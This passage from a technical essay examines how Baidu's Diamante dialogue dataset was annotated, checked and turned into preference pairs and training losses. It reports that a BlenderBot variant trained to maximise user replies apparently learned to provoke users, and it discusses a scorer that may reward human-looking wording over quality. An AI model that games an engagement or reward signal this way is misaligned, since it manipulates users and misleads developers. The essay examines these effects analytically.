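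The suggestions didn't save time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though the aided groups also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The aided groups felt more confident. Schroeder and colleagues also scored GPT-4 against the annotators' labels using F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. Its average rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen its suggestions first. A chatbot's score would be similarly inflated if it were graded by how closely it matches replies that annotators built from its own candidates. Agreement between annotators is also an unreliable sign of quality when they have all seen the same suggestions.

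These were subjective judgements, so some of the added agreement could mean that GPT-4 drew attention to themes people had overlooked. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with right answers. Its 2,784 participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen attributed the figure to an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures by hand and planted errors in some. Everyone saw ten tables. The figures for the first three were either all right or all wrong, to create a first impression. The results come from the other seven, four of which contained an error.

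Participants caught 82 percent of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77 percent of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the annotation rules. The half of participants who had to supply the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy hardly suffered, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth nor the first impression made a difference.

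Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,230 of them had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, and the sceptics in this group caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. For dialogue, this suggests recruiting annotators with a mix of attitudes, since a team of enthusiasts may accept too much, while sceptics may make unnecessary edits.

Both of these experiments concern labels or extracted values. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied free text, which is closer to writing a reply, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that the researchers had configured to generate arguments either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever a writer paused,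 the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word, ignore or replace with a new one.

Five hundred judges then assessed the opinions expressed in the posts. The assistant's slant considerably affected what people wrote and also shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, so its influence went beyond supplying convenient phrasing. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the slant strong to find out what such an assistant could do, and small talk about cats involves fewer opinions that a model could influence. But all of Diamante's candidates came from one model trained on social media comments, so annotators would have seen any slant they shared on every turn.

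None of these experiments had people choose among seven complete replies in a conversation, so their numbers don't apply to Diamante. Schroeder and colleagues think that showing alternatives instead of a single set of suggestions might weaken the effect, and Diamante did show alternatives. Still, the labelling results make it hard to assume that a person who approves a suggestion would have reached the same judgement alone.

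### Failures and how they show in the log

Some problems come from annotators saving effort or trying to look busy, and these usually leave traces.

| Failure | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|
| Accepting the first passable candidate | Many quick selections, mostly from the top of the list despite shuffling |
| Cosmetic edits | Many revisions of one or two characters, often the same ones each time |
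| Needless rewriting | Many rewrites that make the same point as a candidate in other words |
| Pasting from another chatbot | Text that arrives all at once and is longer or more formal than what the person types |

None of these patterns is proof. The first of seven candidates may be excellent, and a two-character edit can reverse a reply's meaning by changing "can" to "can't". The best check is to compare annotators who worked on similar conversations, then read a sample of the work of anyone who stands out.

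Except in extreme cases, the time an annotator takes is a weak guide to accuracy. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between the two, and participants spent as long on the figures they judged wrongly as on those they judged correctly. Slower participants did somewhat better once the researchers took age, attitudes and other factors into account, but the difference was too small to judge individuals fairly by their speed.

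Annotators who believe that their supervisors regard selecting a reply as lazy will make cosmetic edits or needless rewrites, such as adding an exclamation mark to a good candidate or rephrasing it. The resulting reply may be fine as a demonstration, but it suggests a preference that the annotator doesn't have. Supervisors can prevent much of this by paying the same for every action and telling annotators plainly that they are doing their job well when they select a good candidate.

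Pasted chatbot text was a minor worry when Baidu collected Diamante, before ChatGPT, but a developer today should expect it. Detection software is unlikely to help. Artemova and colleagues tested 33 detector configurations and found that machine-written text can escape detection after expert editing. A detector would also flag honest work, since annotators are supposed to submit the model's candidates. Logging keystrokes and paste events is more useful. If a long reply appears in one step and matches none of the candidates, it came from somewhere else, though perhaps only from the annotator's own notes. This check won't catch someone who retypes a chatbot's answer.

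### Checks during the work

Shuffling the candidates also helps to identify careless annotators. When seven candidates appear in random order, an annotator who judges them on their merits should choose the first one listed about 14 percent of the time, or somewhat more. An annotator who chooses it half the time is probably not reading the rest.

Planted bad candidates test attention more directly. The developer occasionally replaces one of the seven candidates with a reply from another conversation, or with one that contradicts an earlier turn, and checks whether anyone selects it. One planted reply is not enough to detect careless annotators, because someone who always submits the top candidate without reading has only a one-in-seven chance of selecting it. But Diamante's annotators handled about 620 replies each, and with a planted reply in every twentieth turn, this annotator would have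 less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding all 31. A few turns on which all seven candidates are bad would detect this sooner, since any selection there is a mistake.

Planted errors should vary in difficulty. Beck and colleagues measured catch rates from 31 to 82 percent, which suggests that obvious errors test only whether annotators are paying attention, while subtle ones show whether they have understood the rules. The log must also mark every reply that contains a planted error so that nobody later mistakes it for the model's own.

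Of these checks, only leaving some turns without candidates measures anchoring. If 10 percent of turns had none, a project of Diamante's size would have about 9,100 replies written unaided. The model should still generate candidates for these turns, but annotators should not see them. The developer can then check whether the other replies resemble their visible candidates more closely than the unaided replies resemble the hidden ones, much as Schroeder and colleagues compared their groups. The developer has to choose the turns at random, and should also leave some whole conversations without candidates, because an annotator writing a single unaided turn is still continuing an exchange that earlier suggestions helped to write.

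A large difference wouldn't prove that the candidates did harm, since people may adopt a suggestion because it is better than what they had in mind. One way to find out is to ask other annotators which kind of reply they prefer, without telling them which is which. A similar blind comparison of a revised reply with its source candidate reveals cosmetic edits. If readers regularly see no improvement in one annotator's revisions, that annotator needs to know.

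Projects can ask annotators to explain their choices, as Baichuan does for errors with highlights and notes. But if only revisions and rewrites require a reason, annotators have an incentive to select a reply to avoid the extra work. Similarly, in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer figures when they had to supply a correct value. A project that wants reasons should ask for them on a small random sample of turns, whether the annotator selected, revised or rewrote the reply.

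### A live score during editing

All of these checks find problems after the annotator has submitted a reply. *REAM#* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2021) describes one that works while the annotator is still editing, though the researchers had a different purpose. Some automatic tests grade a chatbot by comparing its reply with a set of reference replies, so poor references make the grades unreliable. The researchers trained a model to predict how well such grades would agree with human ratings for any given set of references.

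The annotator sees a candidate reply retrieved from a large database and the predicted score for the set of replies if this one were added. If the reply is relevant and the score rises, she can keep it. Otherwise she edits the reply and checks the score again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, she drops that candidate and moves on. In Gao and colleagues' examples, a good reply that differs from the existing ones raises the score, a repetition lowers it slightly, and an irrelevant reply lowers it sharply.

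An experiment tested this with six annotators and 30 opening messages. Three annotators saw the score, and three rewrote unsuitable replies without it. Within a few rounds, the annotators who saw the score produced references whose grades agreed fairly well with human ratings. The other group's results fluctuated, and its final sets could be worse than much smaller ones made with the score. Six people is a very small sample, and the experiment measured the same quantity that the model had learned to predict. It doesn't show that replies written with the score were more enjoyable to read.

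Showing annotators a general quality score during training data collection would create its own anchoring problem. Annotators would adjust their wording until the score rose, and the chatbot would then learn from replies that suited the scoring model. Narrow warnings are less risky. The interface could flag a reply that nearly repeats an earlier turn, or a revision that changes only the punctuation, and let the annotator decide whether that matters.

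## Turning the annotation record into demonstrations and preference pairs

After the checks, developers have a log of turns, each with a context, seven candidates, an action and a final reply. Every final reply is a demonstration, whichever action produced it. Preferences take more work to extract, because the annotator never compared replies in pairs and each action supports different comparisons.

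An annotator who selects a reply prefers it to the six others on the screen, but her choice doesn't rank those six.

When an annotator revises a candidate reply, the clearest comparison is between the revised reply and the original, since she saw the original and chose to change it. The evidence that the revised reply is also better than the other six candidates is less direct, because she passed over them before writing it. It depends on her having preferred the original to those six and the revision to the original.

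If she did prefer the source, it also ranks above the other six. Lu and colleagues don't use this comparison, and they treat all the candidates on a turn as equals in training. That is defensible, because an annotator may pick the candidate that is easiest to improve rather than the best one. In the half-marathon example, she might revise the steak reply because it gives her more to work with, although "That's great" would be the better one to send unchanged.

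An annotator who rewrites prefers her own reply to all seven candidates but doesn't rank the candidates against each other. If she followed Diamante's instructions, she found none of the seven appropriate.

Some of these comparisons are uncertain, as the cat conversation shows. The source candidate was probably "If he eats hairballs, you can give him some hairball remedies." Another candidate, "Feed him some hairball remedies," gives the same advice in fewer words, and the annotator may have had no preference between them. A third, "It is okay. My cat eats hairballs, too," contains the kind of reassurance she added to her final reply. She may have combined two candidates, in which case one of the replies she borrowed from counts as rejected.

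### Counting the pairs

For 100 turns at Diamante's shares of 18, 41 and 41 percent, the comparisons add up as follows.

| Action | Comparison | Pairs per turn | Pairs in 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Selected reply over the six others | 6 | 108 |
| Revise | Revised reply over its source candidate | 1 | 41 |
| Revise | Revised reply over the six others | 6 | 246 |
| Rewrite | New reply over all seven candidates | 7 | 287 |
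| Revise | Source candidate over the six others (unused in Diamante) | 6 | 246 |

Revised replies are therefore preferred in 287 pairs, as many as rewritten ones, and the total is 682 without the unused comparisons. Including them would raise the total to 928, but each revised turn would then supply 13 pairs, and revised turns would account for 57 percent of the pairs although they are only 41 percent of the turns. A developer who wants every turn to count equally can divide the weight of each pair by the number of pairs from its turn.

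Openings have no candidates and so produce no pairs. Lu and colleagues don't say whether their published shares include openings. If openings count as rewrites, 100 utterances contain about seven openings and 34 real rewrites, which reduces the number of pairs from 682 to about 633. The whole dataset produces close to 620,000 pairs either way. Applying 682 pairs per 100 utterances to all 98,115 utterances would give about 669,000, nearly 50,000 too many.

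Diamante's training uses only some of these. On each pass through the data, it draws one of the displayed candidates for every final reply, along with a random reply from elsewhere in the dataset. If the candidate is identical to the final reply, it draws another candidate. It ranks the final reply above the candidate and the candidate above the random reply. Lu and colleagues claim only that the random reply is worse "in most cases", since it may happen to fit the conversation.

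Training makes five passes, with a new draw each time. If all seven candidates on a revised turn are equally likely to be drawn, five draws cover fewer than four different candidates on average. The source candidate is never drawn on 46 percent of revised turns, so training misses the most direct comparison on those turns. A developer who has recorded the source can easily avoid this by including it in at least one pass.

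### Why the pairs are not independent

All seven pairs from a rewritten turn come from one decision about one context. If the annotator misread the conversation and wrote a poor reply, all seven are wrong. The 682 pairs come from only 100 decisions, so they contain much less information than 682 separate judgements would. One person could have made all 100, since the average Diamante annotator handled about 620 turns.

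Repetition can also lead a preference scorer to memorise the final reply, which wins every pair from its turn, instead of learning what makes it better. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had two pairs won by each good edit. They put both in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update, so that the edit didn't appear again in a separate update. This gave slightly better results on held-out data than putting the pairs in different batches.

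The same problem affects testing. If some pairs from a turn go into the training set and others into the test set, the scorer is tested on a winning reply it was trained on. Consecutive turns overlap too, because each final reply becomes part of the next context. Each conversation should therefore go entirely into one set, as appears to be the case in Diamante, which has 5,838 conversations for training and 500 each for validation and testing. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they also kept the annotators separate. If the same people contributed to both sets, the test shows less about how well the scorer predicts new people's preferences.

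### Candidates the annotator may not have read

The pair counts assume that the annotator read every candidate. Search engine researchers dealt with the same assumption much earlier, because someone who clicks on the third result may never have looked at the fourth. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of students using Google to answer ten questions. They obtained usable recordings from 29 people in the main part of the study.

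They tended to read from the top down. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second 83 percent of the time and the first 74 percent. They had looked at the fourth 48 percent of the time, the fifth 22 percent and the sixth 9 percent.

Joachims and colleagues therefore proposed counting a click as a preference only over unclicked results higher in the list. Suppose someone sees seven results and clicks on the first, third and fifth. The third is then preferred to the second, and the fifth is preferred to the second and fourth. The first, sixth and seventh results appear in no pair.

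To test this rule, the researchers showed judges the results in random order and asked them to rank them. The pairs inferred from clicks matched the judges' preferences 81 percent of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90 percent of the time. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers secretly swapped Google's top two results or reversed the whole list, and the rule still matched the judges at least about 80 percent of the time.

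Under the rule, selecting the fourth candidate in Diamante's list would produce three pairs instead of six. If selections were spread evenly over the seven positions, the average would also be three, and the 108 pairs from selections would fall to 54. A revised reply would be preferred to its source and to the candidates above the source, so with the same even spread, the 287 pairs from revisions would fall to 164.

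In the cat conversation, the source candidate is fifth on the screen. The rule would keep the pairs that prefer the final reply to that candidate and the four above it, but drop the pairs with the last two. One of these two is the suggestion to see a vet, which would no longer enter training as a worse reply. The other is the reassuring reply. If the annotator did borrow from it, she had read past the fifth candidate, and the rule is too cautious in this case.

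The rule can't be applied to rewrites, because an annotator who writes from scratch doesn't click on a candidate to show how far she has read. She may start typing after reading two candidates if she already knows what she wants to say, even though she is supposed to read all seven before deciding that none is appropriate. If the interface logs the time of the first keystroke, a developer can drop the pairs from turns where she started typing too soon to have read all seven.

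For selections and revisions, the rule is probably stricter than Diamante needs. The students paid less attention to lower results partly because those results were off the screen, whereas seven short replies easily fit on one. Annotators are also there to compare replies, while a search user can stop at the first adequate result. Developers could reasonably compromise by giving full weight to pairs whose rejected candidate was listed above the chosen one, and less weight to pairs whose rejected candidate was listed below it. They could also ask other people to compare the replies in a sample of both kinds of pair, without showing them what the annotator chose. If these people agree with the annotator equally often on both kinds, developers can weight them equally.

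The search study is also a reason not to label every selected reply good and every rejected one bad. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the order of Google's results, people clicked on pages that the judges considered less relevant, because the pages near the top were worse. Similarly, a reply that an annotator selects from a weak batch may be worse than one she rejects from a strong batch. Diamante reduces this problem by letting annotators revise or rewrite replies, but comparisons are still safest between replies to the same context.

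### Ties and personal taste

Even if the annotator reads all seven candidates, two may be equally good. She can send only one, so the other becomes a rejected reply.

Explicit ratings handle this better. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues had three to five people compare each pair of replies and let them answer that neither was valid. They removed a pair if even one person gave this answer. For each remaining pair, they averaged the three ratings that agreed most closely. When the average rounded to zero, they released the pair as a tie but didn't train their preference scorers on it.

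Meta also discarded pairs that annotators rated as close. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators rated the reply they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta trained only on pairs in the top two categories.

In a select-or-revise record, a narrow preference looks the same as a strong one. Developers can remove some of the narrow ones by dropping rejected candidates that paraphrase the final reply. Diamante's check catches only identical text, so it would keep a paraphrase as the losing reply. But developers shouldn't apply the paraphrase filter to a candidate that the annotator revised into the final reply, because a small edit may be exactly the fix the annotator wanted.

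Edits can also reflect the editor's personal taste. HelpSteer3's editors were supposed to follow other people's feedback, but early on they often changed what they themselves thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues call these "bad edits" and had the tasks redone, which gave them 3,274 pairs of a bad and a good edit of the same reply. On average, bad edits shortened the reply by 122 characters, while good ones lengthened it by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors who followed their own opinions cut text because deleting is easier than writing.

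These edits are bad in that they did not follow the feedback, though some readers might still have liked them. The researchers could identify them only because they could compare them with written feedback. Diamante's annotators had no such feedback, so every edit counts as an improvement on the reply it changed, even if it only suits the annotator's taste.

With one annotator per turn, there is also no second opinion to balance the first. A project could give several people the same sample of turns, with the same context and candidates. If they often choose different candidates, the single choices in the rest of the dataset should be trusted less.

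### How other projects rank edited replies

Llama 3's annotators could improve the reply they had chosen by editing it or by giving the model feedback and having it try again. For part of the data, this produced a ranking of three replies, with the edited reply first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third, which contains three preference pairs.

Llama 3's preference for the chosen reply over the rejected one corresponds to the comparison that Diamante leaves out, between a source candidate and the other candidates. The preference is more reliable in Llama 3 because annotators stated it before they began to edit. In Diamante, annotators pick the best candidate and the one to work on with the same click. Asking them on a few turns to mark the best candidate before doing anything else would show how often it differs from the one they choose to work on.

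In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, a good edit ranks above both the bad edit and the original reply. Wang and colleagues added the comparison with the original after training an editing model to imitate the human edits. About 30 percent of the time, this model returned the reply unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. They think this happened because people who edit a reply keep most of it, especially the beginning, so a model can match most of the text by copying. After further training with a scorer built from the ranked edits, the model stopped returning replies unchanged.

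Diamante's chatbot couldn't copy in this way because it doesn't receive the source candidate as input. But the HelpSteer3 result shows a limit of demonstrations made from light edits. Such a demonstration is mostly text the model generated, and nothing in it marks the few words the annotator changed. A preference pair shows those changes because it includes both versions.

An edited reply can also be better than the original and still be a poor demonstration. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that this happens if someone makes only some of the necessary changes, although the preference for the edited reply over the original still holds. They tested this with language models acting as users of a writing assistant, each with hidden style preferences such as brevity or a question-and-answer format. "Strong" users edited replies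 to satisfy all their preferences, while "weak" users picked only a few to satisfy each time.

The researchers then measured how much a strong user had to edit the trained model's replies, relative to their length. For summaries, the ratio was 0.95 before training. SFT on the strong users' edits lowered it to 0.54, while SFT on the weak users' edits lowered it only to 0.93, with large differences between runs. Preference training on the same weak edits lowered it to 0.83. For emails, the strong users' edits had a much smaller advantage as demonstrations, giving 0.42 compared with 0.45 for the weak users' edits. These users were programs with fixed preferences, so the numbers don't carry over to people, but the results support treating a hasty revision as stronger evidence of a preference than of what a good reply should look like.

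Misra and colleagues also use the size of the edit as a cost, on the principle that a reply needing more changes was worse to begin with. They count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the edited version. A reply that the user leaves unchanged has a cost of zero. It provides no preference pair, because the user saw no alternative, whereas an unchanged reply in Diamante provides six pairs.

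The same edit cost could be calculated for Diamante's revisions, but it would be less meaningful for such short replies. Changing "steak" to "noodles" corrects a serious contradiction with a one-word edit, while an annotator with spare time may replace half of a good sentence. Misra and colleagues assume that edits are of reasonable quality because users need the text for their own work. Paid annotators don't have that incentive, which is another reason to check what they changed as well as how much.

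### Signals from user behaviour

A deployed chatbot is a cheaper source of implicit feedback, because its users react to replies without being asked to annotate. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, together with the messages users sent back. They labelled each reply good or bad according to what the user did next. In one version, a reply was good if the user answered at all. In others, the answer had to be at least 20 words long, or contain at least five words and sound positive or joyful.

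For each of these signals, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation and the reply. The chatbot then generated 20 candidates and sent the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers compared these replies with the original BlenderBot's, and a language model checked both for unwanted behaviour. The net preference below is the percentage of comparisons that the new version won minus the percentage it lost.

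| Signal | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| User answered | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Answer of 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| Positive answer of five words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 41% |
| Joyful answer of five words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

Of the signals in the table, only long answers and joyful ones led to a statistically significant improvement. Training on whether the user answered made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly without making people like it more. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to provoke people into replying. The version trained on long answers was also less friendly, perhaps because a long answer can be a tirade. Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial replies, but the researchers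 note that a chatbot trained this way may avoid serious subjects. All four versions also asked for information more often than the original.

An annotator's choice judges a reply more directly than a user's reaction does, and it comes with alternatives for the same context, whereas BlenderBot's users saw one reply at a time. But a real user's reaction shows how the person who received the reply felt about it. Diamante's conversations can't show this if the same annotator wrote both sides, as seems likely. A long or cheerful answer would then show only how the annotator chose to continue the conversation.

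## Training a dialogue model on the replies and the preferences

Diamante trains one network both to write replies, using the demonstrations, and to score them, using the preference pairs. The network is PLATO-XL with one extra layer, which turns its internal representation of a context and a reply into a single score.

Google also used one model, LaMDA, to write and judge replies, but trained the two abilities in separate stages. Lu and colleagues train both at once, because a model trained on a new task can lose some of its ability at the previous one.

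### The imitation loss and the preference loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is higher the worse the model does on an example. Diamante's imitation loss is the usual one for SFT:

imitation loss = −log p(H | c)

Here c is the context, H is the final reply, log is the natural logarithm, and p(H | c) is the probability that the model writes exactly H in that context. The model writes one token at a time, so this probability is the product of the token probabilities. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the product is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. Raising any of the three probabilities lowers the loss.

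The preference loss compares the final reply with two others. M is one of the candidates that the annotator saw, and R is a random reply from elsewhere in the dataset. The model gives each reply a score, written s(c, H) for the final reply, and the loss is an average over three comparisons:

preference loss = −( log σ(s(c, H) − s(c, M)) + log σ(s(c, H) − s(c, R)) + log σ(s(c, M) − s(c, R)) ) / 3

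Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). It turns the difference d between two scores into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the model's estimated probability that the first reply is better. Equal scores give 0.5.

For the runner with aching legs, suppose the final reply is "That's great! Did you run the whole way?", the candidate is "That's great," and the random reply is the advice about hairball remedies. The model scores them 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0.

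| Comparison | Difference in score | σ | −log σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reply over candidate | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Final reply over random reply | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Candidate over random reply | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The last column adds up to 0.45, and dividing by three gives a loss of 0.15. A model that gave all three replies the same score would have a loss of 0.69. Swapping the scores of the final reply and the candidate would give a loss of 0.65, which is almost as high.

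The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, so a score of 2.0 has no fixed meaning. A developer can use the scores to rank replies to the same message, but can't assume that a reply scoring 2.0 in one conversation is better than a reply scoring 1.0 in another.

The total loss is the sum of the two losses, with equal weight. But as written, the imitation loss grows with the length of the reply. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.3 each give a loss of 12, far larger than a typical preference loss. Lu and colleagues don't mention averaging over tokens or trying other weights, so it is hard to tell how much each loss influenced the model.

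*PLATO-XL* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2021) describes training the original Chinese model on 1.2 billion pairs of contexts and replies from social media, using 256 graphics processors. Diamante's training set contains only about 78,000 replies, not counting openings, and the training ran on eight newer processors.

### Sampling 20 replies and returning one

In a conversation, the trained model samples 20 replies to each message, scores them and sends the highest-scoring one. Scoring adds very little computation because the model processes only one more token after each reply. Generating 20 replies takes much more computation than generating one, although the computer can produce them in parallel.

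Choosing from a batch of candidate replies can improve a chatbot's output even if the model writes no better than before. Suppose each reply has a 10 percent chance of being engaging. If the chatbot writes 20 independent replies, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one is engaging, and a perfect scorer would always find it. The real gain is smaller because scorers make mistakes and replies from the same model resemble each other. It could still be large, though, which makes it harder to compare models that pick their replies in different ways.

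### The self-chat evaluation

Lu and colleagues tested the result by having each model play both speakers in a conversation, continuing each of 50 selected openings for five rounds. Three crowdworkers scored each sample from 0 to 2 without knowing which model had produced it, and the majority score was the final score.

Raters scored coherence, informativeness and safety for each utterance, but engagingness only for the conversation as a whole. An engagingness score of 0 means that the rater does not want to talk with this speaker, 1 means that the speaker is a bit boring but still all right to talk to, and 2 means that the rater would like a long conversation.

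| Model | Engagingness | Safety | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDial-GPT | 0.140 | 0.660 | 0.400 | 0.484 |
| CDial-GPT trained with Diamante | 0.480 | 1.368 | 0.960 | 0.968 |
| EVA2.0 | 0.960 | 1.764 | 1.352 | 1.508 |
| PLATO-XL | 1.240 | 1.788 | 1.624 | 1.788 |
| PLATO-XL with SFT on Diamante | 1.600 | 1.908 | 1.820 | 1.912 |
| PLATO-XL with joint training on Diamante | 1.860 | 1.988 | 1.920 | 1.948 |

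CDial-GPT and EVA2.0 are Chinese dialogue models smaller than PLATO-XL. Joint training raised PLATO-XL's average engagingness by half, from 1.240 to 1.860 out of a possible 2, with one score for each of 50 conversations.

The raters agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.468 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). Still, the 31-point gap is large, and disagreement between raters is unlikely to explain all of it.

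The absolute scores mean little outside this test. Bao and colleagues had earlier tested the original PLATO-XL in a very similar way, also with 50 five-round conversations and three raters for each. It scored 1.940 for engagingness, higher than the improved model's 1.860 here. CDial-GPT also scored higher in the earlier test, with 0.460 instead of 0.140. The openings, the raters or the sampling settings may have differed. The comparison between the models in the table still holds, but it doesn't show that people generally found the original PLATO-XL boring.

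Training with Diamante more than tripled the engagingness of CDial-GPT, which has about a hundredth of PLATO-XL's parameters. PLATO-XL wrote all the candidate replies, so the data is useful even to a model that would have made different mistakes. But the training didn't make up for the difference in size, and CDial-GPT still scored well below PLATO-XL and EVA2.0 models that had no Diamante training.

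### Conversations with people

Having a model talk to itself doesn't test how it responds when a person changes the subject or misunderstands it. Lu and colleagues therefore also had Baidu's own data specialists talk with the chatbot and four commercial products for 7 to 14 rounds, using 20 common topics from a deployed chatbot. Crowdworkers scored these conversations on the same scale, with slightly lower agreement (a kappa of 0.424).

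| Chatbot | Engagingness | Safety | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | 0.75 | 1.42 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| XiaoIce | 1.15 | 1.79 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Xiao AI | 1.20 | 1.88 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Tmall Genie | 1.25 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| PLATO-XL with joint training on Diamante | 1.90 | 1.98 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

The improved model easily beat the other chatbots, but this is weak evidence that the annotations helped, because the comparison did not include the original PLATO-XL. That model had already beaten XiaoIce, Xiao AI and Tmall Genie in a similar earlier test by Bao and colleagues. Some of these products are voice assistants, whose developers did not prioritize long social conversations. The specialists were also Baidu employees, not ordinary users, and presumably knew which chatbot they were talking to.

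This test is therefore best read as a check that the self-chat result holds when people talk to the model. Measuring what the annotations added would have required the specialists to talk to PLATO-XL before and after training, ideally without knowing which version they were talking to.

### What joint training added

The self-chat table partly separates the contribution of the demonstrations from that of the preferences. SFT on the final replies raised engagingness from 1.240 to 1.600, and joint training raised it further to 1.860. The demonstrations account for 0.36 of the 0.62 improvement, or a little under 60 percent. Joint training hardly changed coherence compared with SFT, but it raised informativeness by 0.10 and safety by 0.08.

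Crowdworkers also compared the self-chats of the two trained models directly. They preferred the model with joint training in 74 percent of comparisons and the model with SFT alone in 4 percent, and the rest were ties.

However, the two models also chose their replies differently. The model trained with SFT alone picked the reply it gave the highest probability, whereas the jointly trained model picked the one with the highest preference score. The final gain of 0.26 may therefore have come from the preference loss teaching the network to write better replies, from the scorer picking better ones out of a similar batch, or both. Choosing by probability may also have held the SFT model back, since the most probable replies tend to be short and bland.

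Lu and colleagues don't say how many replies the SFT model had to choose from. Two further tests would have separated the effects:

- Let the jointly trained model choose by probability. If it still beats the SFT model, its writing has improved.
- Let the SFT model write 20 replies and have the jointly trained model's scorer choose among them. If this does as well as the full system, the benefit comes from choosing.

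The second explanation seems more likely, because the preference loss acts only on the scores and can affect how the model writes replies only through the layers that both outputs share. If the improvement does come from choosing among replies, the chatbot has to keep writing 20 replies for every one it sends, which takes more computation.

### Preference or authorship

The best direct evidence about the scorer comes from a test that ranked the annotator's final reply against the seven displayed candidates. The jointly trained scorer ranked the final reply first in 54.4 percent of cases, compared with 11.2 percent for generation probability after SFT and 12.5 percent by chance. The scorer had therefore learned something about the final replies that generation probability doesn't capture.

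The scorer may have learned to recognize human writing as well as what people prefer. Annotators revised or rewrote 82 percent of the final replies, so most contain human wording, while PLATO-XL wrote every candidate. A scorer could therefore do well by detecting who wrote a reply. People may use rarer words, different punctuation or a slightly different length, none of which necessarily makes a reply more enjoyable. When the chatbot is in use, the model writes all 20 replies, so a scorer that had learned only to detect authorship would pick the one that looked most human.

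The preference loss partly protects against this. It ranks PLATO-XL's candidate above the random reply, which comes from Diamante and so probably contains human wording too. A scorer that rewarded only human wording would get this comparison wrong, so it must at least learn that a reply has to fit the conversation. But a scorer could still satisfy all three comparisons by ranking relevant replies above irrelevant ones and then favoring human wording among the relevant replies, so the confound remains between the final reply and the candidate.

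Lu and colleagues could have checked this with the data they had, but they report only the overall figure. On the turns where the annotator selected a candidate unchanged, PLATO-XL wrote all seven replies, so a scorer could not pick out the selected reply by its authorship. Guessing would put it first 14 percent of the time, and a much better result on these turns would be evidence that the scorer had learned the annotators' preferences. These turns make up 19 percent of the test set. The final reply appears twice in the list for each of them, which makes the chance level for the whole test slightly uncertain.

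As another check, annotators could write some deliberately dull or slightly irrelevant replies, and the developer could test whether the scorer ranks good machine-written replies above them. The scorer probably learned something useful, since raters liked the self-chat conversations it helped to choose. But human wording and quality often go together, and a scorer that relies on human wording will fail on replies that have one without the other.

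### Pairs from ordinary dialogues

Lu and colleagues also tried joint training on DuSinc, a conventional dialogue dataset that has no rejected candidates. They had PLATO-XL write replies to the same contexts and treated the original reply as better than the generated one. They then trained one PLATO-XL on DuSinc with joint training and another with SFT alone, and crowdworkers compared the two models' replies to 100 contexts from the test set. The jointly trained model won 39 percent of the comparisons, lost 9 percent and tied 52 percent.

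No one in this experiment chose between the written reply and the generated one. The preferences were based on the assumption that people write better replies than PLATO-XL, and training on them still improved the chatbot. Select-or-revise annotation is therefore not necessary for this kind of training. Anyone with written conversations and a weaker model can produce such pairs at almost no cost.

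The margin was smaller than in the Diamante comparison, where joint training won 74 percent and lost 4 percent. The Diamante comparison used whole conversations, in which small advantages can add up, while the DuSinc one used single replies, and the datasets also differ. Diamante's larger margin therefore can't be safely attributed to its annotators having seen the candidates they passed over. A fairer experiment would train two scorers on Diamante's final replies, one with the displayed candidates as losing replies and the other with PLATO-XL samples that no annotator had seen.

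On rewritten turns, the two scorers would probably learn much the same thing, because both sets of losing replies would come from the same model. The interface adds more when annotators select or revise a candidate, since a selection compares machine-written replies with each other and a revision pairs a reply with the draft it improved. Ordinary dialogue datasets contain neither comparison. If these comparisons are the main reason to collect preferences this way, it is unfortunate that Diamante's training treats all the candidates alike and often misses the draft that was revised.

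### Three ways to learn from edits

Diamante adds an imitation loss to a preference loss but doesn't explain when each is likely to help. Misra and colleagues address this more directly for a writing assistant that produces one reply, which the user then edits. They describe three ways to learn from the same record.

| Method | What the model learns from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The edited reply, as a demonstration | The edited reply may still have faults |
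| Preference learning | The edited reply as better than the original, using DPO | The record may not cover the comparisons that matter |
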